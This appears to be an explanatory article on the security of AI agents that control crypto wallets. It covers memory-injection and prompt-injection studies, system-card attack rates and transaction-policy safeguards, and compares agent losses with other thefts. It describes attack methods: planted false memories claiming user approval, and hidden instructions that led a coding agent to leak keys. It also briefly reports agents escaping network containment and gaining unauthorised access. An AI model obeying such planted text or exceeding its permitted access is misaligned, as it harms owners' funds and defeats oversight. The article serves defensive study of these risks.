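The weakness extends beyond crypto tasks. *Context manipulation attacks* found that corrupting an agent's memory also worked against web-browsing agents with robust defences against prompt injection.

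### Warnings and requests for confirmation

The warning helped some models much more than others. It cut the success rate of memory injection against Sonnet 3.7 from 75% to 51%, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini. The warning was probably less effective because it contradicted itself. It said that the model couldn't consult the user, but also that it had to get the user's permission before doing anything risky.

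Asking for confirmation gave the lowest attack success rates, but it also reduced the number of tasks the models completed without an attack. GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the basic prompt and only 25 under the confirmation prompt. Sonnet 3.7's total fell from 126 to 101.

This probably exaggerates the drawback in real use. Patlan and colleagues don't describe a simulated user who could reply to a request for confirmation, so a model that correctly stopped to ask may have failed the task. Sonnet 3.7 may have scored better partly because it often went ahead without an answer.

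Attacks could work even when the model was told to ask first, because the confirmation rule was only text in the context, like Freysa's rule against payments. Some planted memories also contradicted the rule by claiming that the user had already approved the action. In DAO/NFT, which included such claims, false memories worked on GPT-4o mini slightly more often with the confirmation prompt (89%) than with the basic one (85%).

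The paper argues that more persuasive false memories are harder to defend against. It describes the Chain attacks as blunt and the DAO/NFT attacks as the most manipulative. The appendix data support this only for the confirmation prompt, where the average success rate across the four models was 29% in Chain and 70% in DAO/NFT. With the other two prompts, the blunt attacks succeeded more often. Persuasiveness seems to have mattered mainly when the attack depended on getting the model to abandon a specific rule.

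The researchers also tried three programs that scan text for prompt injections before the model reads it. PromptGuard 2, from Meta, did best but missed about half of the false memories. DataSentinel caught the fewest and raised a false alarm on 40% of ordinary tasks.

### Training on false memories

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They used 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests without them. Each example included short reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that led to the right function.

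In one example, a user asks for a price chart, and the planted memory contains an instruction to send all charts to a certain address for safekeeping. The model answer explains why the agent needs only the chart function and ignores the planted instruction.

They tested the result on the 31 single-step tasks and their 121 attacks.

| Version of Qwen | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
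|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Original with a defensive prompt | 83.9% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.1% | 85.1% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks from 103 to 2. It also led the model to complete far more of the users' tasks under attack, whereas the defensive prompt made it complete fewer. Fine-tuning was less effective when the researchers left the written reasoning out of the training examples, with 8.3% of attacks succeeding.

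This is a big improvement, and it shows that a model can be trained to trust its own history less. But the researchers report it only for single-step tasks, and multi-step ones may be harder. In the appendix, they also tested Sonnet 3.7 on both kinds of task. The warning cut the success rate of memory injection from 84% to 17% on single-step tasks, but only from 75% to 51% on multi-step tasks.

This may be partly because a single-step request already contains most of what the agent needs, so a model could score well by ignoring its memory. Patlan and colleagues don't report testing the fine-tuned model on requests that depend on a genuine memory.

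The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody rewrote the false memories to get past the fine-tuned model. An attacker with a copy of the model could test thousands of versions of the false memories in private and send only one that worked, without paying for each failure as Freysa's players did.

Two successes in 121 attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the attacks were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.8%.

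### A hundred attempts at 1.7%

A success rate of 1.7% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 1.7% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.983^100, or about 82%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after about 41 attempts. These results depend heavily on the original rate, which is uncertain. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 18%, and at 5.8% success is almost certain.

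After an attacker plants a false memory in an agent, each payment request can serve as another attempt at the attack, so the number of attempts may depend more on how many requests the agent receives than on how hard the attacker works.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy, so sending it 100 times is much less likely to succeed than sending 100 different messages. The operator may also notice the failures and block the sender. For both reasons, the formula can overstate the risk. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and improve the next message, in which case the formula may understate it.

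In published tests, the similarity between attempts often seems to matter more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 99% chance within 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, so later attempts helped much less than independent ones would have.

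### Tests of newer models

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through trial and error, and web browsing with attacks by professional testers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

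| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the tasks, attackers, number of attempts and safeguards all differed. In the first two tests, the safeguards were programs that inspect tool results for injected instructions. The browser test added a second program that can block a dangerous tool call.

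The attacks also varied in how closely they targeted Opus 5. The coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. The computer-use attacker optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. Anthropic points out that real attackers risk detection with each attempt and rarely know the exact set-up, so its tests are harsher than ordinary use in those respects.

The model itself had become more resistant to attacks. In the coding test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 0.56% of the time against Opus 5. In the browser test, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70%.

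Patlan and colleagues found that more capable models resisted attacks better, but an operator can't assume that the most capable model is the safest one to connect to a wallet. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is more capable.

### One weak scenario can be enough

An average over all attempts can hide a serious weakness. In the computer-use test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have affected about nine scenarios.

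This pattern is good news for most operators, because their agent may never face the situation in which it fails. But a thief would look for that situation. If Mara's agent were safe with emails and web pages but vulnerable to a certain kind of invoice, an attacker who discovered this would send it that kind of invoice.

The meaning of a published rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a "breach rate" of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test. They probably show the share of scenarios the attacker broke at least once, rather than the share of attempts that worked.

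The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its hopeful headline on zero failures in the browser test. That impressive result depended on both the model and its safeguards. On its own, the model failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even with the safeguards, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% in similar ones, and each attacker had only ten attempts.

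### Comparing developers

Anthropic also reports a test of several companies' models, which Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and other developers. Its 28 scenarios involve harmful actions that include unintended financial transactions. The researchers collected attacks from a competition and kept 1,130 that tended to work on more than one model.

An attacker with one attempt had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 3.1% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series. With 15 attempts, the chances rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. The most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, against which an attacker had a 16.5% chance of success with 15 attempts.

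Anthropic ran the comparison and has an interest in the result, although outside organisations helped build the test. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference shouldn't have favoured Claude. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to each model.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI also reported a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often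 than those sent directly in chat. A wallet agent that reads invoices or public posts is exposed to attacks through outside content.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that a safety program can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so the model named in a request isn't always the one that answers it. Anthropic included this fallback in its prompt injection tests. That was sensible, because attacks had worked about 12 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Opus 5 in the July coding test.

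### The missing test

These newer results are for prompt injection, which Anthropic's July card defines as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so they don't show how Opus 5 would respond to a false record of its own past. The safeguards may not help much against false memories, because the programs that look for injected instructions inspect tool results, and an agent's software might load a false memory into the context by another route.

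Sonnet 3.7's prompt injection results in CrAIBench would have looked reassuring in a system card, but the model was still vulnerable to memory injection. Low success rates for one attack therefore don't imply low rates for the other. Opus 5 may be much better at resisting both, but its prompt injection results can't establish that.

There is also little evidence about payments. The test with financial transactions gives a single rate for these and other harms, such as stolen or deleted data. The small wallet test of Opus 5.5 described earlier is more like the real thefts, but it ran each task only once. Patlan and colleagues have released CrAIBench's code, so a developer could run its multi-step memory attacks on a current model and let the attacker revise them after each failure.

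## Which safeguards would have stopped each loss?

A fixed list of allowed recipients would have blocked the transfers from Freysa, AIXBT and Grok, as well as the payments in the ElizaOS demonstrations, provided that code outside the model enforced the list and the attackers couldn't add their own addresses to it. AIXBT's attacker might have been able to change the list, because they had access to the operator's control panel.

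An allowlist would also have made Freysa unworkable as a game, since the winner would have been a stranger who wasn't on the list. Spending caps and human approval are less restrictive, but a thief can still take amounts up to the cap, and people sometimes approve bad payments.

### What a transaction policy checks

A transaction policy applies after the model has produced a tool call and before the wallet signs anything. For Mara's payment of 50 USDC to her illustrator, the code might allow a signature only if

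r ∈ R, t ∈ T, x ≤ m and x + s ≤ d

A payment goes through only if the recipient is on the allowlist and the token is one the agent may spend. The amount must also be within the limit for one payment, and the amount plus the total sent in the past 24 hours must be within the daily cap. These rules apply regardless of the model's reasons for paying. Further rules could hold large payments until a person approves them, or make a new recipient wait a day before receiving anything.

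Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists several of these controls. By default, a wallet can send at most $500 in one transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The owner can also pause all transactions, block raw contract calls, or require an allowlist with a "cooldown period", presumably a wait before a new address can receive money, but these three controls are off by default. Each API key, the credential a program uses to reach Bankr's service, has its own limits, and a transaction has to meet both the key's limits and the wallet's.

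An API key can also be read-only, though the owner has to turn this on too. According to Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, this setting removes from the agent's session every tool that can make changes, so a deceived agent has no payment function to call. Anchorage Digital, a custodian for institutions, tells developers to start with read-only keys. Its withdrawals need approval from a quorum, a minimum number of authorised people, and it says never to let an agent give that approval.

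Caps also differ in what they cover. Circle gives a new agent wallet a limit of 100 USDC a month, which the owner can replace with per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps. These apply only to USDC and EURC, a similar token pegged to the euro, so they wouldn't have covered the DRB in Grok's wallet. Coinbase policies can check the amount of ETH or the net change in dollars. A dollar limit on a token like DRB works only if the software has a realistic price for it.

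Even what happens when no rule applies can be confusing. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* says that the software checks the rules in order, applies the first match and rejects a request that matches none. Another Coinbase page says that order doesn't decide between accept and reject rules, and that a request goes through if no policy has a rule for that type of operation.

The two pages may describe different versions, but the difference could cost an operator money. An operator might restrict ordinary transactions but forget about hash signing, in which the wallet signs a short fingerprint of some data without seeing the data itself. The first page implies that the wallet would then refuse to sign a hash, and the second implies that it would sign. Coinbase offers a way to test a policy without signing anything, which seems worth using.

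### Treating the model as untrusted

In the position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers at Google, Nvidia, the security company Gray Swan and several American universities make the general argument for putting these rules outside the model. Operating systems are designed to treat any program as potentially hostile, and restrict which files and devices it can reach. The researchers want developers to treat the model inside an agent the same way.

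They divide the agent into an untrusted part, which includes the model, and a "trusted computing base", the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The trusted part includes the policy and a reference monitor, which is the code that permits or rejects each action. Every action that matters has to go through the monitor, and nothing outside the trusted part should be able to alter it. On this view, if a deceived model requests a forbidden payment and the monitor blocks it, there has been no security failure. It doesn't matter whether the request came from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

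The paper proposes three mechanisms, and each runs into difficulties with language models.

1. Separate instructions from data. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it harder for an attacker to submit data and have the computer run it as a program. Models have no such divide, and the researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. Even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, because a tampered invoice can supply a wrong address without containing any instruction.

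2. Grant least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs. Mara's agent needs to pay a few people in USDC and has no reason to trade NFTs. But she describes its work in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn "pay my usual suppliers" into addresses and amounts. If another language model writes those rules, there is no guarantee that they match what she meant.

3. Control where information flows. The software labels each piece of data with its source and limits how the agent can use it. One rule might be that a payment address must come from Mara or her address book.

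The third mechanism would suit the ElizaOS cases well, but a model mixes everything in its context, so the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries the labels of everything it read. Once Mara's agent has read one stranger's message, a strict rule would block all its payments, including legitimate ones. Ordinary code could avoid this by copying the address from Mara's message into the transaction, so that the model never rewrites it. The paper also points to CaMeL, in which the model writes a plan and a separate interpreter enforces the policy while carrying out the plan.

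The researchers support their position with eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, none of which was a wallet theft. They say all eleven involved a failure to control information. They worked out which controls were missing from each case but did not add them and repeat the attack, so the cases are better evidence of where controls belong than of how well they would work.

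One objection the paper answers is that better models will be enough on their own. It accepts that they reduce the number of successful attacks, but argues that a model's reading of an ambiguous request shouldn't be the only thing that authorises an action. Tightening fixed rules is also safer than upgrading a model. If the rest of the system stays the same, shortening the list of permitted actions can't create a new vulnerability, whereas a newer or more capable model can be weaker against a particular attack.

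The other objection is that capable agents will escape any containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete, because the package service could make outside connections for the agents.

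That diagnosis is fair, but it could apply to almost any breach. A stronger point in favor of wallets is that they have far fewer kinds of action to guard. An agent on a general-purpose computer can affect the outside world in thousands of ways, whereas a plain payment has a recipient, a token and an amount. The advantage shrinks once the wallet can also call any smart contract, as Bankr's wallets can unless the owner blocks it.

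### Checking where a memory came from

When a message arrives, the software could record who sent it and on which channel, instead of judging a memory by its text. It could then use a secret key to compute a short code over the whole record. If somebody later edited the database without the key, the code would no longer match the record.

With these checks, Dorian's fake conversation would still be stored as one message from Dorian, however many speakers it contained. The payment code could then refuse any address that came from his record. A label that only the model reads would give much weaker protection, because Patlan and colleagues found that models often followed planted memories even when the software had marked them as data.

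An even simpler check could have stopped the Discord attack. Mara typed 0x1111…aaaa and the tool call contained 0x9999…ffff, so code could have compared the two addresses and blocked the payment without understanding either message. This wouldn't help if she had written "the same address as last month". In that case, it would be safer to look up the address in a list of suppliers she had confirmed herself than in the agent's conversation history.

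*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that proving where a statement came from doesn't make it safe or correct. If Mara pastes a fraudulent invoice into the chat, the record will accurately show that it came from her.

### The safeguards applied to each case

The table shows how each safeguard would probably have affected the transfers, assuming the attacker used the same method. The false memories column covers both the Discord message and the edited database.

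| Safeguard | Freysa | AIXBT | Grok transfer | ElizaOS: request on X | ElizaOS: false memories | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | The attacker can't add an address |
| $2,000 daily cap | Would stop | Would limit | Would limit | Would not help | Would not help | The cap counts the token, and the wallet rejects any payment that exceeds it |
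| 24-hour delay with an alert | Would stop | Would stop | Would not help | Would stop | Would stop | An owner who wants to keep the money reads the alert and cancels; Grok's wallet had no such owner |
| Read-only access | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | The attacker can't restore the payment function |
| Approval by a person | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | Would stop | The approver sees the true recipient and amount, and silence means no |
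| Integrity checks on memory | Would not help | Would not help | Would not help | Would not help | Would stop | Code enforces the checks, and the attacker can't forge the owner's records |
| Only the owner can order a payment or name its recipient | Would stop | Would not help | Would not help | Would stop | Would stop | The software knows who wrote each message, but accepts any post from AIXBT's or Grok's account as the owner's |

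The cap would have stopped Freysa's payment entirely because approveTransfer could send only the whole pool, which was always above $2,000. But AIXBT's intruder and Grok's attacker could have tried again with smaller amounts. The ElizaOS payments were 0.001 ETH, or about $2 at the time, so no sensible cap would have blocked them. A cap would still have helped if a real thief had used the same trick to ask for more.

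Memory checks wouldn't have stopped the request on X, even in the version that relied on a stored record, because that record was true.

Several AIXBT entries depend on what else the dashboard controlled, which nobody outside the team seems to know. If the intruder could have edited the allowlist, approved payments or turned off alerts there, those safeguards would have given very little protection.

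Grok's wallet was unusual because nobody needed it to make payments. Giving it read-only access, or rejecting any payment whose approval request went unanswered, would therefore not have blocked any payment that anyone needed. A delay with an alert would have protected the money only if Bankr's staff, or someone else who could cancel the payment, had been watching.

After that theft, Bankr's developer recommended controls that included restrictions on API keys and on the internet addresses that can use them, according to CryptoSlate. Bankr says these restrictions apply only to requests made with a key. If so, they wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the order came from a public post. The setting that disables payments from X replies would have stopped it. CryptoSlate also suggests checking encoded text before a chatbot publishes its answer. That might have worked, but xAI would have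 had to do the checking, and it hadn't set up the wallet.

Bankr's current default limits would have blocked a single transfer of about $174,000, which would take 348 days to move at $500 a day. Bankr doesn't say when it introduced these limits, so they may have come after the theft. They also may not have applied to Grok's wallet.

The table omits the 19 May breach of 14 Bankr wallets because its cause is unknown. If the attacker stole login sessions, a cap might have limited the losses, unless the same session could raise it. With a stolen signing key, the attacker might have bypassed Bankr's limits altogether. If one wallet lost $150,000, as some users reported, a $500 cap wasn't protecting it, either because the cap didn't exist yet or because the owner or the attacker had raised or removed it.

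### What a daily cap is worth

Suppose a wallet holds $100,000 and can send at most $2,000 a day. A thief takes control of the agent, and the owner doesn't notice for three days. If the cap holds, the thief can take at most

3 × $2,000 = $6,000

or 6% of the balance. Without a cap, the whole $100,000 could be gone in the first minute. In general, the loss can't exceed the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices, so halving the time it takes to notice is worth as much as halving the cap.

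The calculation depends on how the software defines a day. Bankr counts spending over the past 24 hours. If a wallet instead reset its count at midnight, a thief who started just before midnight could spend on four calendar dates within 72 hours and take $8,000.

The cap also has to count token approvals, which give another address a standing allowance to spend from the wallet. Circle counts an approval at its full amount as soon as the agent submits it, so a $50,000 approval would fail under a $2,000 cap. But its checks don't cancel existing approvals, and whoever holds one can use it without going through Circle. The owner in this example could lose far more than $6,000 if an old approval were still open.

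A simple precaution is to keep less money in the wallet. Bankr recommends a separate account for agents that do real work. If the owner left $2,000 in the agent's wallet, moved the other $98,000 elsewhere, and topped up the wallet by hand, even a thief with the private key could take only $2,000 at a time. Automatic top-ups would undo much of this benefit, since the thief could wait for the next one.

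### When an intruder can edit the policy

In the same example, a thief who can raise the cap to $100,000 doesn't have to wait three days. Permission to change a policy therefore needs more protection than permission to make a payment.

A Coinbase API key needs a separate permission to change policies, so an operator can give the agent a key without that permission. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each change, which helps against someone who has stolen only the agent's login. But Mara's agent reads her email to find invoices, so if the code arrived in the same inbox, an attacker who controlled the agent might be able to get it.

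Another option is to delay any increase in the spending limit but apply reductions at once. With a 48-hour delay, the thief could take $2,000 on each of the first two days and the remaining $96,000 on the third. An owner who took three days to notice would lose everything. A one-week delay would reduce that loss to $6,000, provided the thief couldn't shorten the delay.

A limit can fail without an intruder if the owner sets it wrongly. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, warns developers to use the right number of decimal places. Its pathUSD token uses six decimal places. A developer who assumed 18, common on Ethereum, would turn a limit of 100 pathUSD into one of 100 trillion.

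### What the approver sees

A person can stop a bad payment only if the approval screen shows what the wallet will sign. If the agent writes the summary on that screen, an attacker who has deceived the agent can influence the summary too. The person might read "50 USDC to your illustrator" and approve a transaction that pays the attacker.

The wallet should build the summary from the transaction itself and show it somewhere the agent can't change, such as an app on the user's phone. Showing the name the user has saved for an address and making unknown addresses obvious would also help, because few people will notice the difference between two strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, especially if an attacker has generated one to match the other's first and last digits.

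An approval screen can be accurate and still leave out something important, as with the payment permits studied by You et al. Human approval probably works better for Mara's invoices than for complicated trades, because a simple transfer is easier to check than a call to an unfamiliar contract.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among a system's weak points because they misunderstand prompts and set permissions too broadly. In one of its examples, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked a person before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, a command for testing connections. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that got the agent to read secret keys and leak them through ping's address lookups without asking the person first.

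### Trusted recipients and unknown ones

An allowlist checks only the address, so if a thief takes over the illustrator's wallet, Mara's next payment will pass every check and go to the thief. The cap still limits the loss, and confirming a large payment by phone might catch the problem.

Some allowlist entries also permit more than an owner may realise. Circle explains that its contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls, but not who receives an approval. Adding the USDC contract therefore lets the agent approve any address, including a stranger's, to spend the wallet's USDC, unless a separate rule restricts recipients.

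An agent that tips people on social media can't know all its recipients in advance. Tempo advises leaving the recipient list out of this kind of permission only when a user chooses the recipient at the time of transfer. Instead of a recipient list, a tipping agent would need a small cap and a small balance.

A trading agent may use the same exchange contract every time, so its owner can put that contract on an allowlist, but the token it buys could be new and worthless. If the exchange sends the token to the agent's own wallet, a recipient check may not flag the trade. A limit on the net change in the wallet's dollar value might catch a bad trade, provided the software doesn't rely on a price the fraudster has inflated. The owner could restrict the agent to well-known tokens, but this would also keep it out of the new markets that some crypto traders want it for.

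### The cost in usefulness

Strict policies can block legitimate payments. Under Circle's default limit, Mara could pay her illustrator 50 USDC twice a month, but a third payment would fail. That is a nuisance for a newsletter and would be unworkable for a business that pays hundreds of suppliers.

Human approval also takes time. A trader may miss a good price while waiting for an answer, and an agent that trades all night would need someone awake to approve its trades. A person who has to approve 100 genuine payments a day may also only glance at a fraudulent one.

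human.tech's *Policy Controls* describes a compromise. The agent can spend freely up to a daily limit, and a payment that would take the total over it needs approval. human.tech suggests starting at $50 a day on a real network. An attacker could still take $50 a day without anybody's approval, but the owner would have far fewer requests to check and more reason to look at them carefully.

*Best Practices for Security Safeguards*, from the custody company BitGo, advises clients to decide what counts as a small, medium or large transaction and to review whether their rules "add too much friction". Friction is partly a security question because an owner who finds a limit infuriating may switch it off, and a $5,000 cap that stays on protects more money than a $500 cap that the owner has removed.

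*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that strict information rules can stop agents from doing legitimate work. Older security systems allow controlled exceptions, such as letting software trust a particular outside document for one purpose, but the paper describes authorising them safely as a longstanding challenge.

### Have outsiders tested these controls?

There is little independent evidence that wallet policies work as their developers describe. No public audit seems to exist for the policy systems of Bankr, Circle or Coinbase, and there doesn't seem to be an agreed standard to audit them against.

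On 11 May 2026, a week after the Grok transfer, three security services scanned Bankr's "skill", a package of instructions that tells an AI agent how to use Bankr, and reached three different verdicts. Snyk's *bankr* (2026) failed it as high risk, mainly because the instructions had agents ask users for secrets such as private keys and put them into commands. Socket's *bankr* (2026) warned about the agent's power to sign transactions and act without approval. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *bankr* (2026) passed it as safe, partly because the skill's documentation recommended read-only keys and separate wallets.

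Snyk judged how the skill handled secrets, while Gen Agent Trust Hub gave credit for good advice, which helps explain why they disagreed. None of the three published results reports an attempt to exceed a spending cap.

The hardest level of *APort Vault*, which nobody won, comes closer to a real test because it had a separate authorization layer, but players could only send messages. A better wallet test would give the attacker complete control of the agent, including its login and every function it can call, and check whether any money leaves in a way that violates the wallet's policy. It should also cover approvals, raw contract calls and hash signing, where a rule written for ordinary payments is most likely to have a gap.

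## Are AI agents worse at keeping crypto than people and ordinary software?

We can't tell from public records whether AI agents lose cryptocurrency at a higher rate than people and ordinary software, because nobody publishes the figures needed to calculate a rate for agents. People and ordinary software have lost far more in total, but they also hold far more. Individual thefts are more informative than these totals, and they show that many of the weaknesses behind agents' losses have also led to losses, often large ones, for people and ordinary software.

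### Seven keys on one infected machine

Humanity Protocol, a project that uses palm scans to check that its users are human, protected its main contracts with multisignature wallets, which require signatures from several keys. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Humanity Protocol loses $36 million to employee laptop compromise* explains that different people are supposed to keep those keys on separate devices so that a thief can't get them all at once. On 8 June 2026 a thief used keys from a single computer to take over the project's contracts.

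The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports the project's own findings. The machine held backups of seven private keys, saved there by mistake around June 2025. Three belonged to a wallet with six owners on Ethereum and three to a wallet on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain, and each wallet required only three signatures. The seventh key controlled an administrator's wallet. All the thief's transactions had valid signatures, and the project found no bug in its contracts.

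Humanity hired the security company Quantstamp to investigate. Quantstamp's *Investigation Summary* (2026) traces the break-in to a director who opened an attachment to an email that seemed to come from the Korean exchange Bithumb. Two antivirus programs missed the malware, which gave the thief remote control of the director's Windows computer.

According to both accounts, one computer held enough keys to take over both chains. Quantstamp says it held four keys, along with those for about 150 working wallets. Quantstamp also reports that about 100 million new tokens were created on BNB Smart Chain, while The Defiant reports 300 million.

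The $36 million is an estimate. Quantstamp had found more than $21 million in ETH at the thief's addresses and was still counting the proceeds on the other chain. Unchained puts the loss at $32 million. These figures may all be reasonable, because the thief's sales cut the token's price by about 89%, and the tokens therefore sold for less than they were worth before the sales.

A forged message fooled the director, much as one fooled Freysa's model. The size of each loss depended on how much money a single deceived party could access.

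### A trading bot without a language model

The JaredFromSubway bot lost its funds 12 days later. It is a program that has traded on Ethereum since early 2023, mostly by placing orders just before and after other people's. According to CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, bots of this kind watch pending transactions, simulate how each will move prices and look for a profit. The bot's wallet signs the resulting trades without anyone approving them.

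Neither CertiK nor *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a report by Blockaid, another security company, mentions a language model. Blockaid writes that such a bot's entire advantage is speed. The bot would lose that advantage if it had to wait for a language model. The operator is pseudonymous, so outsiders can't be certain, but it seems safe to treat the bot as conventional software.

The attacker built a fake market with impostor tokens whose prices seemed to offer a small profit. To trade there, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts permission to take a set amount of its real tokens. At first the contracts took the tokens, which used up the permission, and the bot made money, earning about $2 on one early trade. Later, the attacker made the contracts complete the trade without taking the tokens, which left the permission open.

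The bot granted 423 permissions over 42 transactions and never checked whether any were left open. On 20 June the attacker used the open ones to empty the wallet in a single transaction.

The loss was probably about $7.5 million, though some sources give twice that. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) says the operator reported losing about $15 million across several wallets. But The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) traces that claim to an X account that had changed its username eight times and probably belonged to an impersonator. No security firm had traced a loss larger than $7.5 million, and CertiK's list of the stolen tokens totals about that much.

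So conventional automated trading does fail when it relies on hostile input. The attacker never had the bot's key or sent it an instruction. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the bot didn't mistake data for an instruction. It responded to prices as its designer intended, but the prices were false. Perfectly separating instructions from data would help language models a great deal, but it wouldn't have protected this bot.

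The two kinds of system may still differ in how easy they are to fool. The Block reports that the attacker spent several weeks deploying fake tokens, whereas Grok's attacker needed an X account and a post.

### The same mistakes at other keepers

In September 2026 the exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million, although none of its keys were stolen. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* that the company's chief executive said the attackers had exploited a backend system and made fraudulent withdrawals look legitimate, so Bitget's own process approved them. If this account, which the company gave soon after the theft, is right, the failure was much like AIXBT's, where the wallet also executed instructions that came through the expected channel.

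Halborn, a security company, describes two smaller cases in its list of the biggest hacks of May 2026. TrustedVolumes kept a list of approved signers but let an attacker join it. SquidRouterModule, an add-on for shared wallets, accepted any message containing a certain piece of text that was in its public source code. Bankr's rule for Grok was a similarly weak check on who had given an order.

Careful owners who keep their keys offline can lose money too. Coldcard makes a device that stores bitcoin keys offline. According to The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a programming mistake in March 2021 made some of these devices generate keys with predictable software instead of a hardware source of random numbers. On 30 July 2026, somebody emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. Strong evidence links the theft to the flaw, but no public report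 has proved it by rebuilding a victim's key and matching it to an emptied address. Roberts (2026), in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, puts the total at $100 million or more and says the victims believed they had done everything right.

| Keeper | Approximate loss | What failed | Closest agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitget | $387 million | The approval system accepted fraudulent withdrawals | AIXBT |
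| Coldcard owners | At least $100 million | Devices apparently generated guessable keys | None |
| Humanity Protocol | $32–36 million | One computer held enough keys to meet the thresholds | None confirmed |
| JaredFromSubway | $7.5 million | The bot trusted false market data and left permissions open | ElizaOS request on X |
| TrustedVolumes | $6.7 million | An attacker could join the list of approved signers | None confirmed |
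| SquidRouterModule users | $3.2 million | A public piece of text served as proof of identity | Grok |

The table shows that deceiving a model is one of many ways to get a valid signature on a bad transaction. It isn't a random sample, and some of the matches in the last column are only approximate.

### Why totals don't rank safety

The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports Blockaid's finding that crypto projects lost more than $1 billion in the first half of the year. Blockaid's only AI agent case was a $216,000 loss at Bankr, about 0.02% of the total. Blockaid called this the first exploit of its kind, so it either overlooked AIXBT's loss in 2025 or excluded it because the thief had used the dashboard.

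The small share says little about how safe agents are. A useful comparison needs at least a yearly loss rate:

loss rate = value stolen / (average value held × years held)

It also needs the number of attacks, because a wallet that nobody has attacked can have a perfect record and no defences. In this invented example, the different measures give opposite answers:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
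| Value held for one year | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Serious attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Value stolen | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Yearly loss rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Success rate per attack | 1% | 0.01% |

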